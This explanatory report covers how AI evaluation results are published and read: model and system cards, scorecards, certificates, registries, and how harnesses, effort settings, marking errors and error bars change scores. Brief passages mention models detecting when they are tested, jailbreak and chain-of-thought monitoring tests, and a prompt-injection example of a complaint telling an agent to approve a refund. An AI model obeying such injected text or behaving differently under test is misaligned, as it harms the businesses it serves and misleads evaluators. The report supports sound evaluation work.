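# Public disclosure of AI evaluation results: model cards, scorecards and certification registries

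## What is published about an AI system's tests, and by whom

Developers of AI systems publish some of the results of their own tests. External laboratories, government institutes and certification bodies also publish results, either from tests they run or from their reviews of tests run by others. These results appear as percentages on product pages, documents of two to two hundred pages, letter grades, certificates and entries in public lists. Most people who have to judge an AI system never see the tests and rely on these records instead.

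Companies and governments base highly consequential decisions about releasing models partly on test results, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, even though test conditions differ from real use and models increasingly detect when they are being tested. Buyers also use test results. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 call for comments from the US standards agency NIST, lists business decision-makers, procurement specialists and technical integrators among the users of evaluation reports.

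In a hypothetical purchase, an online furniture shop wants a customer-service AI agent that can answer questions about deliveries, look up orders and pay out refunds below a set amount. A software vendor offers such an agent, built on a model it rents from a large AI developer. The shop's buyer has a week to decide and no machine-learning staff. The documents available are the developer's long report on the model, the vendor's two-page sheet with a score of 87%, a "B+" from a rating site, a certificate and a link to a registry.

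### Models, systems and tests

The model is the trained network, and the system is the whole product, which combines the model with instructions, tools and safeguards. In the example, the developer supplies the model and the vendor supplies the system. Even if the developer found that the model almost never gives out private information, the vendor's agent could still read a customer's address to a stranger if the vendor connected it to the order database and forgot to make callers identify themselves.

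An evaluation is a planned test of what a model or system can do or how it behaves. Suppose the vendor writes 200 customer messages, each with a correct outcome (refund, no refund, pass to a human), and gives each one to the agent five times because the agent's answers vary. Each message is a test item and each attempt is a trial. The agent gets 870 of the 1,000 trials right, and the vendor reports 87%. If the vendor then keeps the messages and scoring rule the same so that anyone can use them to compare rival agents, it has made a benchmark.

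People in the field use testing terms differently. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) as a guide for outside evaluators. The guide uses "evaluation" for one set of tasks and "testing run" for the whole session. According to a footnote, others call the single set a "benchmark" and the whole activity "evaluation". The guide also advises evaluators to define in advance what they want to measure, and to make a test for a customer-facing application resemble real use in its prompts, style of interaction and difficulty. For example, a model's score on graduate-level science questions is little help in predicting how well it will handle refund requests for a furniture shop.

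### From test run to registry entry

Up to six kinds of record can come between the vendor's 1,000 trials and the shop's decision. Each tends to be further removed from the agent's actual replies than the one before, but is not always based on it. For example, a certifier may never look at the 87% figure.

A test run produces logs of prompts, replies, tool calls, error codes and timestamps. Few outsiders see these logs, though someone other than the developer can hold them. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that NIST has launched a programme that scores models on hidden test data, so that no model is exposed to the questions in advance. The programme starts with models that handle both images and text, so it is of little help to a shop that needs to know how a model handles refunds.

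A score reduces a test's logs to a number. To interpret that number, a reader needs to know the test items, the prompts and the scoring rule, but often cannot find them. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas et al., 2025) reviewed 68 papers on evaluation reporting and found many complaints that these details are missing or scattered across several documents.

A model card, usually written by the model's developer, gives test results alongside the model's intended uses and limits. A system card is a longer report on a released system that also covers safety tests, safeguards and the reasons for release. Some developers call this longer document a model card or a model report, so the title alone is a poor guide to the contents.

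A scorecard reduces many findings about a model or a company to a few grades or scores. Bond ratings are an older, similar system in which independent services grade corporate bonds from AAA down to C or D, so that investors don't have to study every borrower's accounts. An investor who relies on a rating saves time but doesn't see the reasons behind it, and the same is true of the furniture shop that relies on the B+.

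A certificate is an assessor's statement that a named thing met a named set of requirements at a given time. *Conformity assessment*, a web page from the international standards organisation ISO, describes certification as written assurance from an independent body. ISO writes standards but does not issue certificates. Examples in AI include certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages AI, and for AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents.

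A registry is a public list of systems or organisations with a standard entry for each. Examples include the STAR Registry of the Cloud Security Alliance (an industry association) and the database of high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act.

The usual arrangements are these, with exceptions in every row:

| Record | Who writes it | Who reads it | Who pays | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test run | Developer, vendor, buyer or outside evaluator | The evaluator's own staff | Whoever commissions the test | Seldom anyone outside |
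| Score | Whoever ran the test | Researchers, customers, press | Whoever commissioned the test | Anyone able to repeat the test, if the items and settings are public |
| Model or system card | Developer; sometimes the vendor, for its own product | Researchers, integrators, regulators | The company that writes it | No outsider checks the whole, though some cards include outsiders' findings |
| Grade | Nonprofit, research group or commercial rater | Buyers, investors, press | The rater's funders or customers | Readers, if the rater publishes its method and evidence |
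| Certificate | Certification body | Buyers, business partners, regulators | The company that wants the certificate | An accreditation body, if the certifier has accreditation |
| Registry entry | The listed company or the registry's operator | Buyers, regulators, the public | The operator, the listed company or both | Anyone from a reviewer of the evidence to nobody |

No single record suits every reader. Allison-Hope and Wallace, who both come from corporate sustainability reporting, observe in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (2026) that some readers want to know about the model, others the system and others the corporation. They write that benchmark results may help a researcher or a customer but are unlikely to mean much to an investor or a policymaker. The furniture shop is a customer, but most of its folder is not about the agent it would buy. The long report covers the developer's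 model, and the certificate may cover the vendor's management.

### Where the cards came from

Two groups of researchers proposed the modern documents within a few months of each other in 2018. Both were responding to companies that sold trained models with almost no information about how they performed. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and other researchers later showed that such systems made more errors on darker-skinned women than on other people. Errors like these were discovered only after the products were in use.

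In *FactSheets* (2018), Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, all then at IBM Research, proposed a document for AI services modelled on an existing commercial one, the supplier's declaration of conformity. In such a declaration, a supplier gives written assurance that its product meets a standard, usually based on tests it ran itself. A FactSheet would do this for an AI service, with sections on purpose, performance, safety, security and the history of the data and models. It would cover a service rather than a single model because one service may combine many models, and because a system made of safe parts can be unsafe (and vice versa). Arnold and colleagues wanted suppliers to add results but never delete them, and to issue a new version whenever the service changed. They also argued that disclosure helps to prevent a market for lemons, in which poor goods drive out better ones because buyers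 cannot tell them apart.

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a record of one to two pages to accompany each trained model. The record has nine sections, from basic details and intended use through metrics and data to ethical considerations and caveats. The paper's main recommendation is that developers break results down by group and condition instead of giving one overall figure. Its sample card for a smile detector shows why. When the detector labelled a face as smiling, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups, and an average over all faces would hide that. A second sample card covers two versions of a classifier for abusive comments. Version 1 performed badly on sentences with words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and version 5 did much better, so a reader with the card for the wrong version would be badly misinformed.

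System cards came later and grew out of the same concern that documenting the parts of a system does not describe the whole. In *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues (2022) named datasheets, FactSheets and model cards as predecessors and proposed an overview of a system's components and how they interact. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) presented a pilot system card for how Instagram ranks posts in its feed. Meta explained that the same image classifier can flag harmful content in one product and recommend posts in another, a difference that a model card does not capture.

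The documents became longer with general-purpose models, and their emphasis moved to safety. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. The accompanying system card was 60 pages long, according to a commenter in the LessWrong forum thread *GPT-4*. A footnote in OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, for an image generator, credits both model cards and system cards as inspiration. The documents still have no common format. The *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) compared recent documents from five leading developers and found major differences in scope, depth and structure.

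Companies that build on someone else's model have also begun to write cards. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) argues for this because a company that integrates a model into its product needs to judge the model's risks in that setting, and the model's own card covers only the model. Red Hat, a software company, has published a system card for "Ask Red Hat", a chatbot for its subscribers, that describes the chatbot's components, data sources, purpose and limits. The furniture shop could reasonably ask its vendor for a similar card.

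### Disclosed, confirmed, or up to a requirement

The vendor's web page might include the statements "87% on our refund test", "results confirmed by an independent laboratory" and "certified". These are different claims, and any of them can be true without the other two, but a hurried buyer will read them as weaker and stronger versions of the same praise.

A developer's disclosure is a company's statement about its own product. Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a model card's usefulness and accuracy depend on the integrity of its creators, and they doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards tightly enough to prevent misleading results, whether intended or not. Arnold and colleagues also worried that suppliers could pick flattering test conditions, but they were more hopeful about a solution. If standards define each metric precisely enough, they argued, customers can reproduce the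 results and the industry can escape the burden of third-party testing. So far, Mitchell and colleagues' doubt has held up better. Seven years on, Dhar and colleagues still list unreported prompts and metrics among the obstacles to repeating an evaluation. When they filled in sample reports for versions of two open models, OLMo 2 and Qwen3, they had to enter "N.A" under third-party risk assessment for both.

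The meaning of "an outsider confirmed this" depends on who counts as an outsider. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the standard vocabulary for testing and certification, defines a "third party" as someone who is independent of the provider and has no interest in the object as a user. A consultant who works on the provider's behalf and under its control is still first-party. The standard defines independence as freedom from another's control or authority, so a laboratory can presumably take the provider's fee and remain a third party. Whether the fee biases its judgement is a question of impartiality, which the standard defines separately.

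The same standard distinguishes verification, which can confirm results already obtained, from validation, which can confirm that a claim about a future use is plausible. A laboratory that repeats the vendor's 200 messages and arrives at 87% has verified the score, but it has not shown that the agent will cope with the shop's customers, who will ask about other things and phrase their questions differently. A confirmed result also applies only to the version tested. OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center, an outside group, early access to GPT-4 to look for power-seeking behaviour. The system card attributes the findings to the versions the group evaluated, and a reader cannot assume that the version on sale is one of them.

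What "the system met a requirement" means depends on the requirement. ISO/IEC calls such a statement a declaration if the supplier makes it and certification if a third party does. The requirement may be detailed or general, and it may apply to a product, a process or a whole organisation. For example, if the requirement is that the vendor test its agent every quarter and keep the records, a vendor whose agent mishandles a third of all refunds can still meet it in full. The assurance is also not in itself a legal guarantee, and its issuer can suspend or withdraw it, so the buyer should check its date and status as well as its scope.

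Before signing, the shop could also run its own test by giving the agent a hundred real messages from last month. ISO/IEC would class this as second-party work. The results would be more relevant to the purchase than anything in the folder. But someone has to choose the messages, decide what counts as a right answer and notice when the agent succeeds by luck, and Arnold and colleagues proposed FactSheets partly because many businesses lack the expertise to evaluate AI services.

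## How a test run becomes a published score

The vendor's 87% came from 1,000 trials. Before running them, the vendor had to choose which version of the agent to test, which messages to send, the answer format, the wording of the instructions, which tools to switch on and how long the agent could work on each message. Afterwards, someone had to mark the replies and average the marks. Doing any of these steps differently can change a score by a few points, and sometimes by dozens, even when the model stays the same.

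### Version and items

One name can cover several versions of a model. In December 2024 ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, tested a preview of OpenAI's o3. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, the preview scored 75.7% within a $10,000 limit on computing costs and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. OpenAI released o3 the following April and confirmed that the released version differed from the preview.

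The choice of items also matters, even within one benchmark. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small video games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. With ARC Prize's own test software, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games but only 7.8% on the official leaderboard, which uses games that ARC Prize holds back. (Public items carry a further risk, contamination, because they can end up in a model's training data.)

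### Answer format

The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity group SecureBio, consists of questions about what has gone wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI's report on o3 used a version in which the model picks one correct option, and it showed no improvement over the model's predecessor, o1, with both scoring 59%. SecureBio recommends a harder version in which the model must pick every correct option. When SecureBio tested both models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

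Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, suggest that scores on the easier format may have hit a ceiling, which hid the difference. With five options, a blind guess succeeds one time in five in a single-answer format, but only one time in 31 if any combination of the options could be correct. SecureBio's recommendation came out after the o3 report, so OpenAI could not have followed it, and OpenAI used an early question set that differed slightly from the final one. But the human experts took the harder version, so a chart that puts their scores next to a model's single-answer score makes the model look better by comparison.

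### Prompts, tools and effort

Small differences in a prompt can change what a test reveals. According to the testing notes reposted with ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score*, GPT and Gemini models had been replying with only an action, such as "ACTION1", while other models thought out loud first. ARC Prize changed its prompt because the short replies limited what it could learn from the runs.

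The software around the model, called a harness, can matter far more. It passes prompts to the model, connects the tools and controls what the model remembers from one step to the next. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces GPT-5.6 Sol's low score to two features of ARC Prize's harness. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarises old material instead of deleting it. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

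OpenAI had an obvious interest in the higher number. But ARC Prize found an even larger effect when it tested the next model, GPT-6 Astra, on the held-back games. It ran the model at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts, and with two harnesses. The "Standard" harness is the same for every developer, and the "Provider Adapter" harness keeps the model's reasoning and summarises long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores:

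| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Changing the effort setting moves the score by 45 points with the standard harness but hardly affects it with the adapter. Even with the standard harness, more effort doesn't always raise the score, since "none" beats "low". So nobody can work out a general correction for effort and apply it to other people's scores.

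OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, used the 99.9% figure. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected that the model scored 62.7% with the benchmark's own software. A gap remained in the next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 100% with the adapted setup and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize results quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

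Both numbers are accurate, but they measure different things. ARC Prize defends a setup without provider-specific settings as the fair way to compare models, The Decoder reported. OpenAI replies that customers use its models with those settings on. For a buyer, OpenAI has the stronger argument, provided that the product on offer uses them. The furniture shop should therefore ask which settings the vendor's agent runs with. Mixing the two kinds of score is harder to defend. The table on ARC Prize's *Results* page lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and GPT-6 at 99.95% in one column and does not name a harness for either. Subtracting one from the other gives a rise of 92 points, but the rise is about 55 when both models are run with ARC Prize's own harness.

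Tools do not always raise an AI agent's score. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave five agents 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, once with web search and once without. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 with search and 46 without it, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 both times. GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, solved only 21 with search, compared with 26 without it. Much of that drop came from a sign error early in a set of linked problems, which made the later answers wrong too.

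A model can also be marked wrong because it reached a limit on time or output length. For most tasks, Chandra and colleagues counted a failure if the agent had not finished within eight hours. On one physics problem, Claude Opus 5.5 kept hitting its maximum output length and returned nothing valid. This was scored as a physics error, although the model solved the same problem in the run without web search.

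### Attempts, marking and averaging

An evaluator who gives a model several attempts at each item can score them in more than one way. With four attempts, mean@4 is the average share of attempts that are correct, and pass@4 is the share of items the model gets right at least once. Pass@4 is always at least as high as mean@4. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports both for the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-written questions. Before any corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol had a mean@4 of 47.3% and a pass@4 of 55.9%. Pass@4 is a reasonable measure for a researcher who can recognise the one good answer among four, but a poor one for a shop whose customers get only one reply.

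A person or program must then mark the answers. One question in PHYBench, another physics benchmark, concerns three balls tied together with a rope and a fourth ball resting on top. The reference answer for the tension in the rope is √6P/18, where P is the weight of a ball. GPT-5.6 Sol answered P/(3√6), which is equal, but the marking program gave it zero. An AI model used as the marker can recognise such equivalents, but it also makes mistakes. Chandra and colleagues avoided both problems by adding numerical values to their questions so that each answer was a number.

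The average can also hide large differences between types of message. Suppose 120 of the vendor's 200 messages are delivery questions and 80 are refund requests. If the agent gets 98% of the delivery trials right and 70.5% of the refund trials, its overall score is 87%. A different mix of messages would give a different score for the same agent.

Some percentages measure something other than the share of correct answers. An ARC-AGI-3 score compares the number of actions a model needs with a human baseline. For each level, ARC Prize sets that baseline at the median number of actions among players who completed it. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%, even though people can solve every game.

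### The margin of error

Even with every setting fixed, a score depends partly on which questions are in the test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from an infinite pool of similar ones. The standard error is then the typical distance between the model's score on the sample and the score it would get on the whole pool. For right-or-wrong questions with one attempt each, the formula is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of questions.

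An agent that gets 80% on 200 items has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/200), or about 2.8 percentage points. Its 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 74.5% to 85.5%. If a rival scores 84% on a separate sample of 200 items, its standard error is about 2.6 points. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is √(2.8² + 2.6²), or about 3.8 points. The 95% confidence interval for the rival's 4-point lead therefore runs from roughly −3.5 to +11.5 points. Because that interval includes zero, the test has not established that the rival is better. Each agent would need about 700 items for the interval around a 4-point lead to exclude zero.

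The vendor's 1,000 trials are five attempts at each of 200 messages, so they don't count as 1,000 items. Using 1,000 in the formula gives a standard error of 1.1 points for the 87%. If the agent always succeeds or always fails on a given message, the repeats add no information and the standard error is 2.4 points. The true standard error lies somewhere between the two. Miller splits the variance (the square of the standard error) into a part that comes from the choice of questions and a part that comes from variation in the model's answers. More attempts shrink only the second part. In his worked example, where question difficulty is spread evenly, four attempts at each question halve the variance, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two-thirds.

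Related questions cause the same problem. DROP is a reading test with several questions on each passage, and a model that misreads a passage tends to get several of them wrong. When Miller accounted for this in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error on DROP rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The vendor should check whether its 200 messages include, say, ten rewordings of one complaint about a late sofa.

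A model's temperature setting controls how random its word choices are. Miller advises against lowering it to get steadier scores, because doing so can change the score itself. In one of his examples, a model averages 67% on true-or-false questions at its normal temperature but 75% at zero, because at zero it always gives its more likely answer.

Few published scores come with an error bar. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for calculating error bars, reports that the literature largely treats a score as an exact measurement. When evaluators give a standard error, it is often too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation software understates it by 40 to 60%.

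### Comparing models on the same questions

The rival's 4-point lead is more informative if both agents answer the same 200 messages. Suppose both are right on 158 and both wrong on 30. On 10 messages only the rival is right, and on 2 only the first agent is. The scores are still 80% and 84%, but the comparison now depends on the 12 messages where the agents differ. It no longer matters much whether the sample contained many hard messages, since those lower both scores.

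To get the standard error, the evaluator subtracts one agent's mark from the other's on each message, which gives +1, 0 or −1, and measures how much these differences vary. The standard error here is 1.7 points instead of 3.8, so the interval for the lead runs from about 0.6 to 7.4 points and excludes zero.

The gain depends on the agents getting the same messages wrong. If the rival alone were right on 30 messages and the first agent alone on 22, the lead would still be 4 points, but its standard error would be 3.6, hardly better than with separate samples. Miller calls the reduction in standard error "free" because he expects some agreement even between unrelated models. The reduction can also overturn a first impression. In his fictional comparison of two models, one leads on two of three benchmarks, but only the other model's single lead is statistically significant.

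An outsider can seldom do this calculation, because it needs the marks for each question and most publishers give only totals. Ansari and colleagues similarly could not work out an original pass@4 for CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics, because the testing company Artificial Analysis does not publish its results for each challenge. The shop can avoid the problem more easily by sending the same messages to two vendors' agents and keeping the replies.

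### The fixed items and the wider class

Miller assumes an endless supply of questions, which does not suit every use of a score. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published as NIST AI 800-3, distinguishes two quantities that people tend to confuse. It defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the fixed set of items, and generalized accuracy as performance on all potential items similar to those in the set.

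Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy can have the same estimate but very different margins of error. If an agent gives the same answers every time and scores 80% on 200 messages, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%, but its generalized accuracy is uncertain by about 5.5 points either way, because another 200 messages of the same kind could have been easier or harder. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, points out that two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A difference in benchmark accuracy is enough to support a claim that one model beat another on a named benchmark, but buyers nearly always want to know about generalized accuracy.

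Keller and colleagues also show what evaluators can gain from generalized linear mixed models, a standard tool in other fields. A simple version assumes that the chance p of a right answer depends on the ability of the AI model and the difficulty of the question:

log(p/(1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

The evaluator estimates all the abilities and difficulties together, treating the difficulties as draws from a common distribution. In one study, researchers applied this method to 22 language models on three benchmarks. Their estimates of generalized accuracy were close to the plain averages but had narrower intervals. The method requires more assumptions about the data, only some of which the evaluator can check.

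The method also separates a model's inconsistency on a single question from the differences between questions. A group of models averaged about 83% on two sets of tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, one with word problems about small tables and the other with logical arguments to judge as valid or invalid. The average alone doesn't show how the results varied. On the table problems, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. On the logic problems, they varied more from one attempt to the next at the same question.

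No statistical model can make up for test items that differ from the buyer's intended tasks. Chandra and colleagues invited experts from their own networks, and they say this partly shaped their selection of problems. The 50 problems include seven on quantum field theory and two on particle physics. Even if the set were a random sample, 49 right answers out of 50 would be compatible with a long-run success rate of about 90%.

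### Errors in the answer key

All these calculations assume that the marks are right. When Chandra and colleagues first marked GPT-6 Astra's work, it appeared to have failed several problems besides the one it finally missed. They went back to the physicists who had supplied those problems, who found subtle errors in their own solutions. In each case, Astra's answer matched the corrected solution. After the final runs, the team also discovered that two questions had not fully specified their conventions, and it widened the answer key to accept the alternatives it had seen. Without these checks, the physicists' mistakes would have lowered the published score.

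Ansari and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale. They asked physicists to review six benchmarks and decide whether each apparent failure came from the model, the marker or the question. For the three benchmarks that draw on public exercises and exams, the reviewers blamed the model in only 4 of 152 cases. GPT-5.6 Sol's mean@4 on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the review, although the second figure covers only 116 of the original 202 questions. On CritPt, Artificial Analysis had reported 32.3%. Ansari and colleagues got 82.6% on 56 of the 70 challenges before editing the questions, using solutions derived by their own experts. They had no access to the official solutions, so they could not compare the two sets answer by answer.

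Checks like these tend to push scores up. For four of the six benchmarks, the reviewers looked only at questions where every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol had received a zero. A model that makes the same mistake as the answer key gets the mark, so nobody has a reason to review the question. Such a shared mistake is unlikely when the answer is a long decimal number, but much more likely in the vendor's test, which has only three possible outcomes and where the agent and the person who wrote the key could misread the same refund rule.

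## What model cards and system cards contain and leave out

Developers choose which evaluation scores to publish and what information to include with them. Much of this goes into a model card or system card. Mitchell and colleagues meant their 2018 model card template to fill a page or two. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is more than 300 pages long, but it contains very little about some of the template's original fields.

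### The original template, field by field

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same trained network with different safeguards. Anthropic released Fable for general use and gave Mythos, which has fewer restrictions in biology and cybersecurity, only to vetted partners. The right-hand column of this table shows the information Anthropic provides about them for each of the nine fields.

| Field | What belongs in it | Anthropic's card of June 2026 |
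|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, training method, licence, contact | Developer, date and the two configurations, but no size or architecture |
| Intended use | Main uses and users, and uses the developer advises against | A short paragraph that refers readers to a separate usage policy |
| Factors | Groups of people, equipment and surroundings that could change the results | No single section, but tests on languages and social bias |
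| Metrics | The measures, any cut-off scores, and how the developer estimated variation | Different for each test |
| Evaluation data | The test sets, why the developer chose them and how it prepared them | Dozens of named benchmarks, plus Anthropic's own tests |
| Training data | The same details, or at least the spread of the data across the factors | Half a page on broad types of source and the web crawler |
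| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations of factors | Results test by test, with about 55 pages on capabilities |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, risks to life, possible harms and steps taken against them | About 200 pages on risks, safeguards and the model's behaviour |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns, such as further tests that someone should run | 36 pages on how far to trust the alignment tests |

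The factors are the most important part of the 2018 design. For the furniture shop's agent, they might include the customer's language and the length of the message. The vendor would report results for each factor alone and for combinations, such as long messages in Polish. Cut-off scores matter for models that output a number, because someone has to decide how high a smile detector's score must be to count as a smile.

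This design suits a model with one job. A general-purpose model has no fixed users or surroundings, so its developer can't list the factors for every use, and the company that builds a product on it is better placed to list them. But that doesn't explain why so little is disclosed about training data. *Behold Mythos!*, a news article about the launch, lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. Anthropic describes the data only as a proprietary mix of public web information, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. Mitchell and colleagues expected some secrecy about training data, so they set a minimum disclosure that reveals the make-up of the data without the data itself.

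Most model cards come from much smaller developers, who post them on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 of these cards in *What's documented in AI?* (2024). Developers filled in the section on training most consistently, and the sections on evaluation, limitations and environmental impact least. The *AI Transparency Atlas* looked at 100 cards from the same site a year later. More than 90% covered evaluation metrics, so either practice had improved or the sample was better than average. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation, often superficially. The cards used 947 different section names, including 97 for information about usage, so a reader who searches for "intended use" will miss much of that information.

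### What the latest cards report

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, covers two models, Astra and Sol. Eight days earlier, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced that company's latest pair, again as one model with two sets of safeguards. Anthropic also published a system card for them. Google DeepMind publishes full results in a safety report and a summary in a model card. The latest safety report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), was published in October.

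Some models came with shorter documents or none. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, despite promising at an international summit in Seoul to disclose its models' capabilities and limits. When the card appeared, an AI governance expert called it meagre. Fortune also reported that OpenAI would not publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model".

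**Capability scores.** Anthropic's June card includes results on coding, mathematics, healthcare, office work and many other subjects. OpenAI groups the capability tests in its GPT-6.2 card under three areas of risk: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It published GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3 in a launch announcement. A buyer who wants to know how well a model does ordinary work may therefore have to start with the marketing pages.

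Safety tests cover both what a model refuses to do and what it does when something goes wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports tests of whether the model resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its safeguards), respected warnings, and was honest with users when its search tool broke. Six days after publication, OpenAI added a caution to the section on alignment, which means how far a model's behaviour matches what its developer intends. It wrote that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

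All three developers include tests by outside groups. The GPT-6 Astra card has sections on tests by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, and by Apollo Research, a group that studies deception in AI models. Anthropic used UK AISI and METR, a nonprofit that measures how well models work on their own. The sections on outside testing are short. In Google's report, those on weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation take up about a page each.

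**Risk classification.** Each developer compares its results with thresholds it set itself. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusions that both models reach "Critical", the higher of two levels, for cybersecurity and "High" for biology and chemistry. Astra also reaches "High" for AI self-improvement, and is the first model OpenAI has released to customers at that level.

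Anthropic's and OpenAI's risk labels describe different things. In Anthropic's cards, "low" alignment risk is an overall judgement of how likely the model is to cause harm through its own misbehaviour. OpenAI's "Critical" describes what a model is able to do, so one model could receive both labels.

**Reasons for release.** Developers usually justify releasing a model by arguing that it falls below a threshold, or that it has crossed one but the safeguards are strong enough. OpenAI makes the second argument for GPT-6.2 and cites its "strongest safeguards yet". Anthropic made the first argument for Mythos 5.2 on biological weapons, after a trial in which teams used the model on hard research problems. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored above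 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic decided that the model did not cross its second biological threshold.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with that decision but said Anthropic should make clear what kind of higher number would have changed it. He disagreed with another decision, that the model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, citing METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. Readers can follow Anthropic's reasoning in both cases, but without a stated cut-off, nobody outside the company can check whether it applied the same rule as last time.

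### Comparing one card with another

Even when all three developers report on the same property, they may define it differently. Monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, is one way to catch misbehaviour. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) compared the three companies' latest disclosures on five indicators. OpenAI was the first to report, as part of a standard release, how much a monitor gains from reading this reasoning. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since published results of their own, but Anthropic defines and measures the concepts differently, so the numbers are hard to compare. (Two of the paper's authors assigned the scores and then consulted outside researchers to validate them, but did not have several people score the disclosures independently.)

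Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) ran into the same problem on a larger scale when they collected 22 model and system cards with supporting documents, about 476,000 words in all, for *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* in the newsletter Free Systems. They tried to fit the most useful parts of each release onto a trading card, but found relatively little clean head-to-head evidence. Developers often chose different tests, and even when two cards shared a benchmark, they could differ in effort settings, subsets of tasks or supporting software. Some of this variation is justified, because developers write new tests when the old ones miss a new risk or no longer separate the best models.

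The system cards in the collection average about 30,700 words, or roughly two hours of reading at 250 words a minute. Specialists can look through them for weak results that the developer left out of its summary, but a card that long is nearly useless to the furniture shop's buyer, who has a week to compare several vendors. Shortening a card, however, brings back the problems of the bare score. The trading card for GPT-6 Astra on Free Systems' *Model Cards* site shows 99.9 for ARC-AGI-3 without naming the harness, although the same model scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard harness.

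A buyer of a customer-service agent can skip most of a long card. The most relevant part of Anthropic's June card is the 11 pages on agents, which include tests of prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material the agent will read. For example, a complaint might include a line that tells the agent to approve the refund.

### How much of it can a reader check?

Mahule, in *From Claims to Compliance*, examined 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment from 68 Hugging Face model cards and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford University benchmark project. On a three-point scale, 38.1% of the claims were well supported, 20.1% were unsubstantiated, and the rest were in between. Support was weaker for safety claims, of which 26.3% were well supported and 28.1% were unsubstantiated. An unsubstantiated claim may still be true, but readers can't easily verify it from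 the document.

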